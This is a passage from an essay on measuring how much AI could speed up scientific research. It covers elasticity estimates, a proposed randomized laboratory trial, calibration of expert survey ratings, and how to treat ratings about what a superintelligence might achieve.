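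Estimating θ requires large changes in the inputs. The table applies his formula to two equally important tasks and shows how much faster research goes when only one of them improves.

| θ | One task doubles | One task rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times |
| −0.2 | 1.40 times | 2.8 times |
| 0 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |

Doubling one input in an experiment could hardly distinguish these cases, but raising it tenfold could. Forethought objects that economists' estimates come from changes of about a factor of two, and the same objection applies to small experiments.

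A good trial would randomly assign similar laboratories to four groups. One would carry on as usual, one would get ten times as much AI analysis, one would get ten times as much instrument time, and one would get both. If AI and instruments each helped only a little alone but a lot together, they would be complements. If AI helped nearly as much alone as with the extra instrument time, instrument time would not be the bottleneck.

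The trial would be far too expensive to run on every problem in the sample, but the surveyor could run it on 20 chosen at random and compare the measured speed-ups with the ratings. If raters had predicted a factor of 3 on average and the trials found 1.5, the other ratings would probably be too high as well. Correcting the ratings this way would work best for problems with quick results, because a trial of ageing research would take as long as the research itself.

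### Rating what a greater intelligence would find

The most serious objection to such a survey is that nobody can know what a much greater intelligence would think of. Raters judge a problem by the ways they know of solving it, and a superintelligence might find others. Epoch AI compares this to a chess beginner trying to predict a grandmaster's moves, and accepts that the objection has some truth to it.

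Its reply, as for studies of single technologies, is to ask raters about a large workforce of AIs as good as the top human experts. Raters know what good experts can do, so they can estimate what such a workforce would achieve. That estimate is a lower bound on what superintelligence would achieve. Economists reason like this when they argue that AI merely matching human abilities could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year.

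The reply works, but it helps more against the claim that progress is bottlenecked everywhere than against the claim that it is bottlenecked nowhere. If human-level AI would speed up a problem twentyfold, that problem counts against "everywhere", whatever a greater intelligence might discover. A low rating is only weak evidence against "nowhere", because a superintelligence might do much better on a problem that human-level AI would speed up only 1.2 times.

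For problems with low ratings, raters should write down what limits the speed-up. If it is a physical law, greater intelligence won't help. If every known route involves a long wait, a superintelligence would have to find a new route, and the rater could describe what it would need to do, such as predicting a drug's effects from existing measurements. If the rater can't think of a way forward, the low rating mostly reflects human ignorance.

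The estimate is a lower bound only if the raters are right about human-level AI. A specialist who underestimates how long experiments take could set the bound too high, so it matters to check some ratings against trials. With that check, a survey could give a reasonable minimum for the share of problems that very capable AI would greatly speed up, but not a maximum.
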